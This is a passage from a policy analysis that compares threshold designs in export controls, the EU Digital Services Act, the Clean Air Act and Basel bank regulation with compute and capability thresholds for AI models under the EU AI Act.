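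The measure itself also stopped working. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster faster than the limit allowed. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of performance. In 2006 the government adopted a new measure, which multiplies a machine's speed on precise calculations by a weight that depends on its type of processor. The new limit was 0.75. Ordinary processors had a weight of 0.3, so a computer using them reached the limit at 2.5 trillion operations per second. Officials have since had to raise that limit repeatedly.

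Companies also design products to fit such limits. In October 2022 the US restricted AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections but the same processing power. A year later officials dropped the connection-speed test and tightened the rules.

The main lesson for AI is that a fixed limit on an input needs a timetable for changes from the start. The Digital Services Act is an existing EU example. It puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about 10% of its population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the number by delegated act so that it again equals 10%. The legislature chose the ratio, so the Commission only has to recalculate the number. A compute threshold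 tied to the trend in large training runs could work similarly, but population figures are public and reliable, whereas the Commission would have to estimate much of the data on training runs.

A limit on each computer missed what many computers could do when clustered. In much the same way, a training-compute threshold for each model misses what a group of smaller models can do together, or what one model can do by working on a problem for much longer.

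The reason for raising the export limits applies less well to the AI Act. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) advised the US government to set the limit between the fastest computers that were too widely available to control and the slowest ones that could do important military work. Once foreign buyers could get a machine elsewhere, a licence requirement achieved little and American sellers lost business. A duty to assess risks and report incidents remains useful even when rivals sell equally capable models, because each provider must still examine its own.

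The two points are still a useful check on a compute threshold. A good threshold has to lie above the training compute of harmless models and below that of dangerous ones. If efficient developers train dangerous models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP while others train harmless ones with 4 × 10^25, no single threshold meets both conditions.

### The Clean Air Act: a relative standard that becomes a number

The US Congress used a comparison with the best performers when it rewrote section 112 of the Clean Air Act in 1990. The section covers toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene. For each type of industrial plant, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits, and the Act prescribes the least strict limit the agency may choose:

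- for existing plants, the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the plants for which the EPA has data;
- for existing plants in a category with fewer than 30 members, the average of the best five;
- for new plants, the level achieved by the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose a category has 100 existing plants. Among the cleanest 12, four emit 2 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, four emit 3 and four emit 4. Their average is 3 grams, so the EPA can't set a limit above that, and the four plants that emit 4 grams would fail to meet it.

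The rule settles several points that Article 3(64) leaves open. It specifies the size of the reference set and how to combine the results, and the EPA publishes the limit as a number that each plant can compare with its own measurements. Existing plants also get up to three years to comply.

That number does not change automatically when a rival gets cleaner. The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it as necessary to account for new practices and technology. In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court held that these reviews do not require the agency to recalculate the original minimum from the plants that are cleanest at the time of the review. The EPA therefore first sets the standard relative to other plants, and it then stays fixed unless the agency revises it.

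The comparison has still caused years of litigation. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so the EPA uses a statistical method to estimate a level that the best plants would stay below 99% of the time. In 2013 the appeals court told the agency to explain the method better, and in *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016) the court accepted the explanation. The court also ruled in that case that the EPA had wrongly left some boilers out of the group from which it chose the best performers. Even when a statute gives the exact percentage, people can still go to court over who belongs in the reference set.

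Industry also complained that the EPA chose a different best 12% of plants for each pollutant, which could produce a set of limits that no real plant had met all at once. The court allowed this in *U.S. Sugar*. The every-capability test has much the same problem, because the highest scores come from different models. But a plant owner can install one device for mercury and another for dust, while a developer can't add separately bought skills to a model in the same way. The effect of falling short also differs, since a plant that misses one limit breaks the law, but a model that falls short of one top score would escape the category.

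The percentage would be difficult to copy for AI models. Twelve per cent of the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues scored is about four. The average score of the top four is between 2.5 and 2.7, and only two or three models reach it, all of them from OpenAI. Adding 67 weak models to the sample would expand the reference group from four models to twelve and lower its average, even though the most advanced models had not changed. Factories are too expensive to build just to change an average, but a company can release a small model cheaply.

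Emissions also have agreed units, such as grams of mercury, and instruments can be checked against a standard sample. General capability has no agreed unit, because each index depends on which benchmarks its designers choose. An AI regulator could also turn a comparison with the most advanced models into a published number, but it would first have to choose and defend a scale.

Eight years between reviews would be far too long for AI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would gain 112 points on Epoch AI's index in that time. The EPA has also often missed its eight-year deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue to make it complete overdue reviews.

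### Global banks: a share of the total

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, designed a method for identifying these banks. It scores each bank in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank would be to replace.

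For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. They then average the five category scores. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size. If it scores 150, 200, 100 and 250 in the other categories, its overall score is 200.

A bank with at least 130 points is a global systemically important bank. The method divides these banks into bands about 100 points wide. A bank scoring 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and the next three bands require 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. A bank scoring 530 or more would have to hold 3.5%. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, publishes the list of these banks every November. The 2024 list had 29 banks.

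Several parts of this design would transfer well. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, so a bank can calculate its own score. National supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank, much as the Commission can designate a model. The bands also soften the effect of a small change in score. A bank that falls from 235 points to 225 keeps most of its extra requirement, whereas a provider whose model falls just below the EU's line loses all its Article 55 duties at once.

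A share doesn't reflect absolute size, though. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, although the failure of any one of them could do much more damage. A bank's score can also rise just because other banks shrink. If the bank with 3% of the exposures stayed the same size and all the others shrank by a fifth, its share would rise to about 3.7%.

The US Federal Reserve tried to avoid this when it adopted its own version in 2015. American banks calculate their score by both the Basel method and a second method, and the higher resulting requirement applies. The second method replaces the yearly totals with fixed coefficients based on data from 2012 and 2013, so a bank's score depends only on its own figures. Banks have since complained that inflation and ordinary economic growth push their scores up, which means that a fixed line gradually covers more.

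Some banks also time their activities to lower their scores. Many indicators use year-end figures, and researchers have found that some banks shrink the relevant activities in the last quarter and expand them again afterwards. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. A developer could similarly submit a weakened model for a single official test, and the equivalent remedy would be to test the version on sale repeatedly.

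The central calculation does not work for capability because capability scores, unlike euros of exposure, have an arbitrary zero and so can't be meaningfully added together. Suppose two models score 150 and 100, so the first has 60% of the total. If the index's designers added 100 points to every score, the gap between the models would stay the same, but the first model's share would fall to about 56%.

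Shares make more sense for a model's reach, since users and paid requests can be added up. The Commission could use a model's share of all business users as one indicator when deciding whether to designate it under Annex XIII. Replacing the existing presumption of 10,000 business users with a share would be unwise, because the number of companies that depend on a model can double while its share stays the same.
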